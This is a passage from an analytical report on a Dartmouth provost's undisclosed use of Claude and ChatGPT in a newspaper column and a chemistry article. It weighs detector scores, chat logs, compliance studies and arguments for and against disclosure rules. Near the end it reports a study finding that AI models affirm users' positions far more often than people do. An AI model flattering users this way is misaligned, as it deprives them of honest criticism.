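Schnell's complaint that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers has some basis. Stanford research has suggested that some detectors flag these writers more often. One likely reason is that some earlier detectors measured how predictable the wording was, and people writing in a second language tend to choose common, predictable words.

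The Dartmouth's investigation also looked at how Pangram rated what Schnell had published before ChatGPT's release. Pangram rated it as human, ABC News reported, so his English alone was not enough to cause a false positive. This comparison is more useful here than an average error rate because it uses the same author, writing with the same first language. Harrison Dupré later ran the same check on Alpert.

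It does not show that Pangram is unbiased in general. People who write in a second language also have more reason to use AI for translation or correction, and then face the high flag rates for edited text. Above the Law's *Dear Law Review editors* quotes research on this risk to warn student editors who were relying on Pangram.

The recent work consisted of nine professional articles from 2026, including the Post column and two mathematics papers. The 96% that The Dartmouth reported was the median, or middle, score, so at least five articles scored 96% or more, and up to four could have scored much lower. Palmer wrote that Schnell's work was 96 percent AI-written "across the nine", which sounds more like an average. The Floating Continent described all nine as almost entirely AI-generated, which a median cannot establish.

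Coincidence does not plausibly explain five such scores. Even with an error rate of 1 in 100, the chance of five or more false positives among nine unrelated texts would be about 1 in 80 million. These texts share an author, so a quirk of style that misleads a detector once may mislead it every time, but the older writings make a lifelong quirk unlikely.

Schnell could have picked up a new writing style from reading AI text. The Floating Continent suggests that people who read a lot of it start to write like it, and that habit would appear only after 2022. This might explain a few phrases, but hardly why Pangram classified nearly all of the text in most of his articles as AI.

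The Dartmouth therefore had strong evidence that Schnell had used AI on most of the nine articles, but not strong evidence of how he had used it. Finding a breach also requires checking each publication's rule, because an article that scores 96% may have appeared somewhere that permits AI editing without disclosure.

### What the admissions prove

Schnell made his admissions only after journalists had the scores. Pangram also gave Druckenmiller's column a score of 100%, and he confirmed that he had used AI. After readers became suspicious of a guest column, the Financial Times conceded that AI had shortened it. A high score or a suspicious reader often matters mainly because it leads someone to ask the author, whose answer is better evidence.

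People rarely confess to AI use that never happened, so an admission is reliable evidence that AI was used. Schnell's statement to Semafor was specific to the column, and it was enough under the Post's rule.

His statement of 18 September would have proved much less. It described his habit of developing the arguments and preparing the drafts while using AI to help with language and organization, but it did not identify any article. Most of the AI use he described also counts as general editing, which Wiley exempts, so an editor relying on the statement alone would probably have cleared the chemistry article.

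An author under suspicion has an incentive to understate his AI use, and may sincerely remember using it less than he did. Schnell's email to the journal on 6 October did not mention Claude. The committee could identify the omission because it had the Claude logs.

### What the chat logs prove

A chat log records what the user typed and what the tool replied, usually with the date. It can therefore show whether Schnell asked for proofreading or for something more, which was the key question about the chemistry article. The committee quoted requests from the log, including ones to correct the manuscript files and to supply new figures. A detector could not have distinguished those requests from a request to fix the commas, and it could not have examined the code's history or the figures.

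Logs can also be evidence of what an author knew. Legouge (2026), in *Il avait demandé à Claude si son texte trahissait l’IA*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, reports that Schnell had asked Claude whether his text gave away the use of AI. This suggests that he knew AI had shaped the text and did not want readers to notice, though a person who believes that detectors are biased against him might check even a text he wrote himself. The request is stronger evidence about his honesty than about whether his editing crossed the journal's threshold.

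Logs are also incomplete proof. They contain what Claude suggested, but an author may reject most of it. To establish how much went into the article, someone has to compare Claude's replies with the manuscript from before and after the exchange. A log also covers only one account with one company, and the author may have done the rest of the work elsewhere.

It also matters who supplies the log, because an author who exports his own chats can leave out the damaging ones. Schnell used Claude through Dartmouth, so the committee did not have to rely on chats he had selected. Chats from a personal account would still have been useful, but the committee would have had to consider what might be missing.

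Watermarks, hidden signals that software can look for, may soon provide another source of evidence. CJR reported in August 2026 that Claude was adding one to its text. This could link a published paragraph to Claude without a log or confession, but it would not show whether the author had written a draft first, and it would not help with a column revised in ChatGPT.

### How the committee worked

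Palmer noted that experts say AI detectors can be unreliable. The committee used none, so it avoided an argument about error rates and bias in which Schnell would have had some good points. But without detectors, it could find AI use only where a written record of it existed.

According to Dartmouth College's report, the committee did not have time for a complete review of at least 30 writings. It therefore considered only texts where it could readily establish both AI use and a breach. One condition was that there be evidence of AI editing in Schnell's own messages or the Dartmouth logs.

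This method can support a firm conclusion about one text. For the chemistry article, the committee had the requests and could compare them with the publisher's policy. For the column, there was at least Schnell's public admission. Neither finding depends on what he did in his other 28 or more writings.

The same method cannot produce a rate of breaches, because the count depends on which account an author used as well as on how often he broke the rules. Suppose he broke publishers' rules in ten articles, using his university's Claude account for four and a personal ChatGPT account for six. A committee that had only the university's logs would find four breaches at most, unless he had mentioned the others in an email. If he had used ChatGPT for all ten, it might have found none.

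Two breaches in 30 writings is about 7%, but that is closer to a minimum than an estimate. The true figure could be much higher, though not every text could be a breach if some publishers had no rule. Dividing the two breaches by the number of texts that the committee examined closely wouldn't help, because it chose those texts for their signs of undisclosed AI use, so they were more likely than the rest to contain breaches.

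The total is still more uncertain because the committee had neither an interview with Schnell nor the logs of his personal AI accounts. The logs might have revealed more breaches. They might also have shown that he had asked only for grammar corrections on some articles, which would have helped him at any publication with an exemption like Wiley's.

The Dartmouth's scores cover articles for which the committee may have had no logs, but they cannot fill these gaps because they do not separate exempt editing from the kind an author must disclose. Calculating a rate would require the publisher's rule for each of the 30 or more texts, the drafts, and the logs from every account, and Schnell controlled some of those logs.

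## How often the rules are followed and what happens when they are broken

Most authors who use generative AI probably do not tell their publishers. Researchers cannot observe this use directly, so they estimate how much published text AI has written or edited and compare the estimate with the number of disclosure statements. Estimated use far exceeds disclosed use in both journals and newspapers, though the difference includes use that no rule required authors to disclose.

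### Compliance in journals

The largest comparison, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), covers 5.2 million papers that 5,114 leading journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, 3,556 of these journals required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned authors from using AI, two allowed it without requiring disclosure, and 1,529 had no policy that the researchers could identify. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure.

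He and Bu used a statistical method that estimates AI use across a large batch of papers but cannot show whether any single paper used it. Roughly, the method finds the mixture of human and AI writing that best matches how often words appear in the batch. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human-written abstracts and 11% of AI-written ones. If it appears in 3% of a journal's abstracts, AI probably wrote about a fifth of them, because 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%. The real calculation combines many words.

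They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements about AI help with writing, and found 76, or about one in a thousand. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later. But they estimated that by then 40 papers showed signs of AI for every one that disclosed it, which implies that AI was used in about 17% of papers.

The 40-to-1 ratio overstates how often authors broke a rule. Some of the journals had no rule, and He and Bu did not know when the others had adopted theirs. Their method cannot distinguish polishing text with AI from drafting it with AI, so it counts authors who used AI only in ways that a rule like Wiley's exempts. They also looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements, so they may have missed some that Elsevier's authors put in a separate section before the references.

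Compliance is low even after allowing generously for all this. If 36 of every 40 authors had nothing to disclose, only one of the remaining four disclosed.

AI use grew about as fast in journals with policies as in those without. This is only a weak criticism of disclosure rules, because they don't ask authors to stop using AI. About 70% of the journals had a policy, and those journals published two-thirds of the papers with a disclosure. This is more worrying, because it is roughly what one would expect if the policies had no effect on disclosure. With only 76 papers, though, a modest effect could easily go unnoticed.

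The American Association for Cancer Research had better data because it could examine submissions to its own journals. For *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, its employees Evanko and Di Natale ran 46,500 abstracts from 2021 to 2024 through an AI detector. The study covered ten of the association's journals. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025), quoting a report in Nature, identifies the detector as Pangram's. The only interest Evanko and Di Natale declared was Evanko's seat on the advisory board of the conference where they presented the work.

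The AI detector Pangram flagged 2,749 of the 11,959 abstracts submitted in 2024, or 23%. It had wrongly flagged 40 of the 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT's release. At that rate, it would have flagged only about 26 of the abstracts from 2024 by mistake.

The association requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit a manuscript, but fewer than 25% did so, Price reports. The association also analyzed 7,177 manuscripts from the first half of 2025 and found signs of AI in 36% of the abstracts, but only 9% of all submissions came with a disclosure. At least three-quarters of the flagged manuscripts therefore had no disclosure. Some of their authors may have used AI only to edit or translate, which the detector could not distinguish from drafting.

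This is probably the best available estimate of compliance, because all the authors were subject to the same publisher's rule and the publisher could see their disclosures. But it comes from a single field, and cancer researchers and chemists may behave differently.

In late 2023 the association also banned peer reviewers from using generative AI. The number of flagged reviews fell that quarter, then climbed again. In 2024 Evanko and Di Natale found AI text in 348 of 7,211 reviewers' comments (4.8%), which reviewers could not defend as permitted editing.

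### Compliance in newspapers

Fewer newspaper writers are subject to an AI-disclosure rule. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examined 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram classified 9.1% of them as partly or wholly AI-generated. The researchers read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed AI use.

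Two of the study's authors, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, work for Pangram Labs, and Requarth criticized the study's ties to the company. Those ties matter more for the 9.1% figure, which relies on the detector's accuracy, than for the count of seven disclosures, which anyone can check by reading the articles.

Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it and two banned it. The study shows that readers rarely learn about AI use, but not that most of these writers broke a rule.

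The opinion pages of the Post, the Times and the Journal are closer to Schnell's case. In a second collection of 44,803 opinion pieces from the three papers, the share that Pangram flagged rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. In the summer of 2025, it flagged 5.5% of the Post's opinion pieces but 0.55% of the paper's other articles. Pangram almost never flagged pieces by regular columnists, but it flagged many more by politicians, executives and scientists who wrote as guests.

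Semafor's later test flagged 50 of 310 guest articles, or 16%. AI use may well have grown in the intervening year, but the two figures are not directly comparable because only Russell and colleagues included staff columnists.

The researchers recommended that newspapers ask outside writers who submit an article to state whether they have used AI. The Post already has such a requirement on paper, and still published Schnell's column. A statement gives an honest writer a reason to think and gives the editor something to cite afterwards, but it does not help the editor catch a writer who answers carelessly or falsely.

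### What a journal can do

Wiley's April 2025 guidelines give the editor the final say on AI use, including in articles that the journal has already published. Editors usually rely on COPE for the procedure, but COPE cannot itself amend or withdraw an article.

Editors can easily correct a missing disclosure before publication. *From Detection to Disclosure* (2025), an account of a COPE forum on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, advises them to ask the authors whether they used AI and have them update the disclosure statement. An editor should not reject a manuscript on suspicion alone, but may reject it if the authors cannot settle the concern. Some publishers' policies, such as John Benjamins' *AI policy*, warn authors that failure to disclose is possible grounds for rejection.

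After publication, the editor has to decide how much to tell readers and whether they can still rely on the article. If the editor lacks the information to decide, COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) recommend an expression of concern, which warns readers of an unresolved problem. The table applies COPE's advice and an unofficial workflow in *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* to Schnell's article.

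| Step | When it is appropriate | What it would involve for "Reaction Acceleration" |
|---|---|---|
| Query to the author | There are credible signs of undisclosed AI use | Asking Schnell for his Claude and ChatGPT logs and for the manuscript before and after the edits |
| Expression of concern | The concern is credible, but the evidence is incomplete or the inquiry will take months | A public notice while the editor checks the code and figures |
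| Correction | The error is small, leaves the conclusions intact and does not involve misconduct | Adding a disclosure that names both tools |
| Retraction | The findings are unreliable, or the author misrepresented the work | Withdrawing the article, most likely because a result or figure proved wrong |
| Notice to the employer | There is evidence of research misconduct | Little, since Dartmouth has already investigated |

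COPE's guidance is ambiguous about a sound paper whose author hid his use of AI. Its 2025 guidelines added "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence" to the kinds of misrepresentation that justify retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. Read literally, that would let an editor retract Schnell's article even if every equation in it is right. But COPE also says retraction is meant to correct the literature, "not to punish the authors". If AI improved the prose of a reliable paper, an editor who retracted it would be telling chemists to ignore results they could safely use.

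A correction therefore seems more appropriate for Schnell's article, provided that the editor first checks the figures and the code. The workflow reserves corrections for errors without misconduct, so an editor who regards the omission as misconduct might disagree. *Undeclared AI-Assisted Academic Writing as a Form of Research Misconduct* notes that editors often cannot establish whether an author used AI. ChemSystemsChem does not have that problem, because Schnell has admitted using it.

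A journal usually tells a researcher's employer about suspected misconduct, and the employer then investigates. In Schnell's case, Dartmouth investigated before the journal had taken any known public action. The journal does not have to follow Dartmouth's conclusions or wait for further ones. Retraction Watch reports that an unfinished institutional investigation should not delay a retraction, and that a retraction notice should mention relevant outside investigations.

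### What journals have done in practice

Journals rarely use these powers. In *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, Glynn (2024) collected 500 published papers that seemed to contain undeclared AI text, mostly by searching for phrases such as "as an AI language model". Journals had amended or withdrawn only 15 of them, or 3%. They retracted six, published corrections to five and silently changed the online text of five, including one that also received a correction.

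These cases were easy to spot because the authors had left a chatbot's phrases in the text. Journals presumably act even less often on AI writing that a careful author has cleaned up. Some of the 500 papers appeared in obscure journals that may enforce few rules of any kind, but about a fifth came from major publishers.

In March 2024 the journal PLOS ONE published a paper on blended learning, which combines online and classroom teaching. Its reference list contained the words "regenerate response", the label of a button in early versions of ChatGPT. The editors rechecked the list and found that 18 of the 76 references did not seem to exist. PLOS ONE retracted the paper the next month. The retraction notice records a claim that only Grammarly, a writing tool, had been used.

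The invented references made the paper unreliable, so the retraction is easy to justify under COPE's guidance. The editors might never have checked the paper without the stray button label.

The second case is closer to what ChemSystemsChem might do. A paper in the European Journal of Mass Spectrometry, about measuring the drug nadolol in rats' blood plasma, also contained apparent ChatGPT text. Its publisher, Sage, required authors to disclose such help. The journal issued a correction saying that the acknowledgements now disclosed it, but Glynn found no disclosure in the article itself, and the AI text was still there. Of the five published corrections in the collection, only one made the article comply with its publisher's rule.

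The median time from publication was 120 days for the corrections and 50 days for the retractions. By 5 December 2026, "Reaction Acceleration" had been online for 80 days, and 60 days had passed since Schnell's email to the journal. The lack of a public correction is therefore not yet unusual. The journal could have told readers about the problem in the meantime by publishing an expression of concern.

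Glynn argues that authors learn from lax enforcement that they need not disclose AI use. He compares AI use with financial conflicts of interest. Medical journals publish some researchers whom drug companies have paid, but expect them to disclose the payments. Disclosure became routine, he says, because hiding a conflict carried a severe penalty and admitting one usually did not. The comparison is persuasive about incentives, but hidden AI use is harder to discover than a hidden payment.

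### What a newspaper can do

An editor who learns before publication that a guest writer used AI can reject the column or ask for a new version. After publication, the newspaper can add a note, correct errors, withdraw the column or stop accepting the writer's work. American newspapers have no shared procedure like COPE's for choosing among these responses.

Newspapers have much more power over their own staff than over outside contributors. The Michigan Daily, a student newspaper, bans generative AI in its content and warns that an editor can fire any staff member who uses it, Russell and colleagues report. The Post could not fire Schnell. The strongest penalty available to it was probably to refuse his next column and say publicly why. That would embarrass a provost but have little effect on someone who never planned to write another column.

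Newspapers could make their rules easier to enforce by asking guest writers to keep a record of their AI use. Russell and colleagues recommend this for reporters, mainly to make disclosures more informative. Editors could also ask to see the record when readers complain. A guest who used ChatGPT for one paragraph could show the exchange, and anyone who refused would at least have to explain why.

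### How Dartmouth came to enforce the publishers' rules

Dartmouth acted because journalists had published the detector results and students and professors were demanding a response. Palmer describes the committee as President Beilock's answer to that outcry. Neither publisher is known to have complained to Dartmouth, which did not write either rule that Schnell broke.

A university has an interest in whether its professors keep their promises to journals, because it hires and promotes them partly for what they publish and benefits from their reputations. But Dartmouth had no AI rule of its own that plainly covered a provost's newspaper column, so Beilock told the committee to use the publishers' criteria. The committee then used its findings under those criteria, along with others about Schnell's candour, to judge him against three general Dartmouth policies.

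The first is Dartmouth's *Code of Ethical Conduct*, which covers trustees, faculty, staff and student employees. It commits the college to "the highest ethical standards" and calls for a culture of integrity, trust and openness. The second is Dartmouth's *Academic Honor Principle* (2024), which replaced a version from 1962. It makes faculty and staff, as well as students, responsible for honesty in "teaching, learning, scholarship, and creative work". The third is the medical school's policy on professionalism for faculty, other academics and staff.

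The Honor Principle's statement of these duties covers dishonesty about AI use even though it does not mention AI. Similarly, if a historian told a publisher that she had permission to print ten photographs when she had it for only six, Dartmouth could find her dishonest without having a rule about photographs. In Schnell's case, the publishers' rules established what he should have told an editor, and Dartmouth's policies made his failure to do so a matter for his employer.

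Deciding whether a broken rule is also a failure of integrity requires judgement, because an author who misreads Wiley's threshold has broken the rule but may not have been dishonest. The committee's separate finding that Schnell "was not forthcoming" matters because it concerns his honesty about AI use, not just a missing paragraph. His email to the journal, which mentioned ChatGPT but not Claude, is some of the clearest public evidence for that finding.

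The committee said it was not following the procedures for complaints under these policies, which limits what its findings can support. In a disciplinary case, a university normally tells the accused person the specific charge, lets them answer the evidence, and allows an appeal. Schnell had an opportunity to speak to the committee and did not take it. But the committee was gathering facts for the president, on a deadline of less than four weeks, and Dartmouth College's report describes the work as "limited factfinding completed to date".

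The committee also recommended no disciplinary action, so it did not impose the resignation as a penalty. Presidents can generally replace senior administrators without a disciplinary hearing, but Schnell is leaving the university altogether. Former provosts often return to teaching and research, and a university usually has to go through a formal process to remove a tenured professor. His departure made that process unnecessary, and no disciplinary panel will test the committee's findings.

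### Did Dartmouth have a clear rule?

Some academics think Dartmouth treated Schnell unfairly because its own rules were unclear. The College Fix's *Provost resigned after probe over AI use* (2026) quotes one scholar who asked, "Who can hang a man in the wild, wild west", referring to AI in higher education.

The objection has some force, because Dartmouth's detailed AI rules, the *Guidelines on using Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for Coursework*, apply to undergraduates and special students who are not taking a degree. They do not cover a professor's articles or a provost's columns. Students who accused Schnell of breaking them were mistaken about their scope, although the wider Honor Principle did apply to him.

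The comparison with students is still embarrassing. The guidelines forbid generative AI in submitted coursework unless the instructor allows it, and require students to acknowledge any use. One sample acknowledgement, for an essay that Claude only proofread, gives the full prompt, the model's version and the date. A student who followed that example would disclose AI proofreading, which Wiley exempts professional scientists from disclosing.

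Under the guidelines, students also cannot use a failure to clarify an instructor's expectations as an excuse. Schnell said of the chemistry article that he had not checked the journal's new instructions. The Office of the Provost is responsible for the guidelines and last revised them on 2 September 2025, two months after he took charge of it. He may have had little to do with the wording, but he almost certainly knew that Dartmouth expected people to find out which AI rules applied to them.

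The best reply to the objection is that the publishers' rules were already written when Schnell chose to submit his work to the journal and the newspaper, and he could have learned what they required in a few minutes. The committee also focused on texts whose publishers had a rule when he submitted them, and did not apply 2026 attitudes about AI to work that no rule covered.

This reply is stronger for the column than for the article, because the Post's ban is easier to interpret than Wiley's threshold. It also does not fully answer the complaint about Dartmouth's own policies, because a professor reading them in 2025 would have known that he had to be honest, but not that he could lose his position for omitting an AI disclosure.

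In Dartmouth College's announcement of the resignation, Beilock partly supports the critics by writing that the community has yet to "establish shared AI norms". Nearly 400 people had attended a campus discussion on AI earlier that month. Dartmouth could remove much of the uncertainty by telling faculty that they must follow the AI policy of any publisher they submit work to, and what may happen if they do not.

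### Did it enforce the rules selectively?

The sociologist Anne Hendershott argues in *Dartmouth Sacrifices Its Provost to the AI Panic* (2026) that Dartmouth spent years promoting AI and then made its provost a scapegoat for using it. She thinks his critics cared only that he had used AI, not what he had used it for. She writes that nothing in the public record suggests that AI supplied his expertise, findings or judgement.

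She may be right about the expertise, but neither publisher's rule depends on it. Her complaint that critics ignored the purpose of the AI use applies to the Post's rule, which bars AI changes of every kind, but not to the committee's finding on the chemistry article, which specifies editing, code and figures. Encouraging people to use AI is also consistent with expecting them to disclose it, and Wiley does both.

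Selective enforcement is a more serious problem. If three-quarters of the cancer researchers with flagged abstracts had not disclosed AI use, Schnell was probably far from the only author at Dartmouth with a missing statement. No comparable review of another Dartmouth professor's work is publicly known. He came under scrutiny because Semafor happened to test a month of guest columns and because a provost is newsworthy. He also faced far heavier consequences than usual, given that 97% of the papers in Glynn's collection had not even been corrected.

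Schnell's breach is still a breach even if others broke the same rules, but their breaches do bear on whether the response to his was fair. If Dartmouth had forced out a junior chemist for the same omission while ignoring a hundred similar ones, most people would think that unjust.

Dartmouth had better reasons to examine Schnell than it would have had to examine the chemist. Schnell was responsible for academic standards, and his office issued the rules under which students could be disciplined for similar omissions. Palmer reports that students and faculty were objecting to a perceived double standard, and not examining him would have confirmed it. His lack of cooperation with the committee made his position worse than a missing disclosure alone would have.

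Those reasons justify reviewing him first, but they don't justify stopping there. Dartmouth could ask every author to check recent papers against the publishers' rules and submit late disclosures without penalty, and then enforce the rules from a stated date. Even then, Dartmouth would more easily catch professors who used its own Claude accounts than those who paid for ChatGPT themselves.

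## Whether AI editing should have to be disclosed

Enforcing the publishers' rules more evenly would be an improvement only if authors should have to disclose AI editing. It is hard to argue that readers have no interest in knowing that ChatGPT wrote a paper's first draft. That argument is much stronger when the author wrote the draft herself and had ChatGPT improve the prose.

### The case against a duty

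Hendershott compares Schnell's use of AI to the work of the copy editor on her ninth book. The editor fixed grammar and run-on sentences, pointed out unclear arguments and incorrect dates, revised some sentences and removed clichés. Readers don't expect writers to disclose that kind of help. Hendershott thinks that if AI had made the same changes, she might have been treated as Schnell was.

She would have broken the rule at the Post, but she would probably have had little or nothing to disclose at ChemSystemsChem, because Wiley exempts general editing. Her example therefore counts more against a ban than against a disclosure threshold. She also writes that there is "a big difference between outsourcing thought and refining expression". That distinction is a kind of threshold, and it doesn't excuse an author for hiding outsourced thought.

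The blog Tax Research UK makes a broader objection. Its author dictates first drafts to a phone, organises ideas with mind-map software and makes charts in a spreadsheet, and nobody asks for a notice about any of it. But dictation software writes down words the author has already chosen, while a chatbot that rewrites a paragraph chooses many words the author may not have thought of.

In his defense, Schnell told the student newspaper, "I am fully responsible for any text under my signature." If an author will answer for every claim, readers have someone to hold to account, and it may not matter where each sentence came from. The software engineer Indradhanush Gupta went further and stopped crediting Claude on his code because he thinks naming an AI co-author gives people a way to avoid blame for mistakes.

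AI editing is especially useful to people who write in a second language. Schnell speaks and writes five languages, according to Hendershott. A chemist in Caracas who can't afford a professional English editor can now get much of the same help from a chatbot. If she has to disclose that help, while a native speaker with equally good results has nothing to disclose, the notice draws attention from her chemistry to her English. AI detectors may also be more likely to flag her work.

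The scholarly case against requiring disclosure comes from Schilke and Reimann, who argue in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* that authors who obey a disclosure rule may lose trust while those who ignore it lose nothing. They think a mandate needs robust enforcement to avoid punishing the people who comply, but they don't conclude that disclosure should never be required.

### The case for a duty

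The writing teacher and columnist John Warner answered Schnell's claim of responsibility with "Indeed, but he didn't write that text." Warner (2026), in *AI for Me, but Not for Thee*, accepts that Pangram makes mistakes and relies mainly on Schnell's own admissions. Readers normally take a byline to mean that the author wrote the text and stands behind it, but Schnell's defence covers only whether he stands behind it.

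The Floating Continent makes a similar point with an example from programming. A compiler turns a programmer's code into instructions for a processor. Programmers answer for the finished program, but they don't claim to have written the compiler's output. Distinguishing that output from their own code also helps them find the source of a mistake. An author can likewise take full responsibility for an article and still say that Claude rewrote part of it.

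The analogy fits a writer who gives a chatbot an outline better than one who gives it a finished draft, since an edited draft may keep many of the author's sentences. But it still answers Gupta, because a writer can credit a tool and also accept the blame.

Readers also use prose as evidence about its author. A clear explanation of a difficult derivation used to suggest that the author understood it, and a careful column suggested that the writer had spent time on the question. If a chatbot made the text clear or careful, the text is weaker evidence of the author's understanding or effort.

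Rewording can also change what a text claims. NBC News' *Using AI makes writing more bland, study finds* reports that language models altered writers' voice, tone and intended meaning in a study by researchers from Google and several universities. Suppose a chemist writes that a reaction "appears to accelerate" above a certain temperature, and an AI tool shortens this to "accelerates". The edit removes a qualification that her data may require, but she might easily accept it as language editing.

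### Whether writers can tell what AI contributed

A disclosure rule depends on authors knowing what to disclose. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then write a sentence about each. Participants did each step either alone or with a chatbot. A week later, they had to say where each idea and sentence had come from.

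Participants did worst when they had mixed their own work with the chatbot's. If the idea was theirs but the chatbot had helped with the sentence, their odds of correctly identifying the idea's source were 86% lower than when they had done both alone. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For example, someone who is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1, and cutting those odds by 86% leaves about 2.7 to 1, or 73% correct. Participants also overestimated how well they had done.

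A forgetful author might also make the opposite error and credit AI with her own idea. Someone who has worked on an article for months will probably remember more than someone who wrote 40 short sentences for an experiment. Still, a disclosure written from memory is less reliable than one based on notes or chat logs. Schnell could have checked his logs before he wrote to the journal on 6 October.

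Writers can remember how they used AI without recognising how it influenced them. In *Feels like thinking*, Requarth (2026) points out that Schnell and Druckenmiller both said the ideas were theirs even if AI had worked on the words. He doubts that writers can know this, and cites an experiment by researchers at Anthropic.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts work with an AI agent to evaluate a fictional farming programme. The analysts faced four choices with two defensible options each, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of cost. A coin flip secretly determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

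The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. If nobody deliberately chose the opposite of what the agent suggested, its preference determined about 72% of the choices. The analysts would have matched it by chance on half of the other 28%, which adds the remaining 14 percentage points.

More than half of the participants rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, so poor memory doesn't explain the omission.

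This experiment tested data analysis, not editing. The analysts had no stake in an invented farm and lost nothing by following a reasonable suggestion. A provost with settled views about degrees might be harder to sway. But *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes similar evidence from writing. In a study published in Science Advances, people wrote essays on subjects such as the death penalty with biased autocomplete suggestions. Their attitudes shifted towards the suggestions, and most didn't notice. Warning them beforehand made no difference.

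These results suggest that publishers should ask authors what they did with AI, not how much it influenced them. An author can check whether he asked Claude to rewrite the introduction, but even an honest author may be unable to say whether a tool influenced his key arguments, as Wiley asks. Turner (2026) also concludes, in *AI advice and expert judgment*, that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture.

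### How disclosure affects trust

In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested whether people trust someone less after learning that he used AI for tasks ranging from communication to data analysis and art. Their 13 experiments had more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, and disclosure consistently reduced trust. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology, but it didn't disappear. Schilke and Reimann found that wording the notice differently or making disclosure compulsory didn't help.

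In their 2026 follow-up, for example, ninety-four people imagined working at a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half learned that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the other half saw no mention of AI. Average trust in him was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a moderate difference of 0.46 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw no disclosure would be the more trusting about 63% of the time.

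A second experiment by the same team confirmed the pattern. But a dismissal letter is unusually personal, and people may resent a manager who leaves it to a chatbot. They might care much less if a chemist used one to correct grammar.

In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) used news articles and varied how much the disclosure notice revealed. They analysed responses from 34 people, who rated each article and said whether they would subscribe to the outlet.

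| Notice about AI use | Average trust in the article, out of 15 | Would subscribe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.26 | 50% |
| One line | 10.43 | 44% |
| Detailed | 9.94 | 28% |

The one-line notice did not measurably reduce trust, though a study this small could miss a modest drop. The detailed notice reduced trust in lifestyle articles but not in political ones. Even so, 22 of the 34 participants preferred it, and almost all of them accepted AI in editing.

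Other results are mixed. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) lists further studies that found penalties for disclosure in news, but an advertising study found effects in both directions. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), an experiment on research summaries, disclosure helped. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) reports that readers without a notice speculated about who had written the text, while a notice settled their suspicions and increased trust. Readers also rated abstracts that a person wrote and AI edited as the clearest.

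Disclosing AI editing of a research article may carry little or no penalty. The experiments that found the clearest penalties mostly tested other kinds of work or heavier use of AI.

Whether readers' loss of trust counts against disclosure is also debatable. If readers trust a column less because ChatGPT shaped its argument, they evidently consider that fact relevant, and a writer who hides it gains trust they would otherwise withhold. But if they think less of a sound chemistry paper because AI corrected its verbs, the notice leads them to misjudge its quality. This is a good reason to require disclosure only of substantial uses.

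### What this means for voluntary compliance

An author who expects to lose trust has a reason to say nothing. Being exposed by someone else costs even more trust, Schilke and Reimann write in an article for the University of Arizona, but exposure is uncertain. On average, silence is cheaper whenever

chance of exposure × cost of exposure < cost of disclosing

If exposure harms an author three times as much as disclosure does, the author is better off not disclosing as long as the chance of exposure is below one in three. If the chance is only 3%, exposure would have to do more than 33 times as much harm for disclosure to be the better choice. For Schnell it probably did, but most authors can expect milder consequences.

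Not everyone makes this calculation. *Expectations and Practices* cites a survey of 777 researchers in which the possible reasons for not disclosing included judging their own use appropriate and feeling that using AI had become normal. Clearer rules might persuade those authors, but would do little to persuade those who fear a penalty. Participants in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), a study of a form that helps authors write disclosure statements, often saw disclosure as an "honour" system because nobody verifies it.

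### How far the comparison with a human editor holds

Hendershott is right that authors rarely disclose copy-editing, but they often acknowledge other human help. Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, examined 11,718 economics working papers and found that 40% of those from before ChatGPT's release thanked a research assistant, compared with 37% of those from afterwards. Only about one in twenty recent papers disclosed AI use. Medical journals also ask authors to acknowledge help with writing. Having Claude correct code and make figures is closer to using a research assistant than a copy editor.

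It also matters that Hendershott and her editor went through several rounds with tracked changes, so she could see each correction and respond to it. A chatbot often returns a complete new version, and the author has to compare it with the original or ask for a list of changes, as Schnell did. An author has a good claim to have been edited in the traditional sense if they check every change, but not if they paste in the new version after a quick read.

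A good human editor will also tell a writer when an argument doesn't work, but chatbots tend to be more agreeable. Requarth cites a study in Science in which 11 AI models affirmed users' positions nearly 50 percent more often than people did. A column that ChatGPT has "refined" may therefore have received less criticism than readers would assume from its polish.

Few professors could pay someone to rework two articles a month, so readers could once assume that professors wrote most of their own prose. AI makes heavy rewriting almost free, so that assumption is no longer safe. But the low cost is also the best thing about AI editing, because it gives poorly funded researchers help that only richer colleagues could afford before.

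An author is just as responsible for a mistake introduced by an AI program as for one introduced by a human copy editor. Light AI editing is also comparable to human copy editing when the author reviews each change, so a rule that requires disclosure of comma changes made by Claude but not those made by a copy editor is hard to defend.

### Four possible rules

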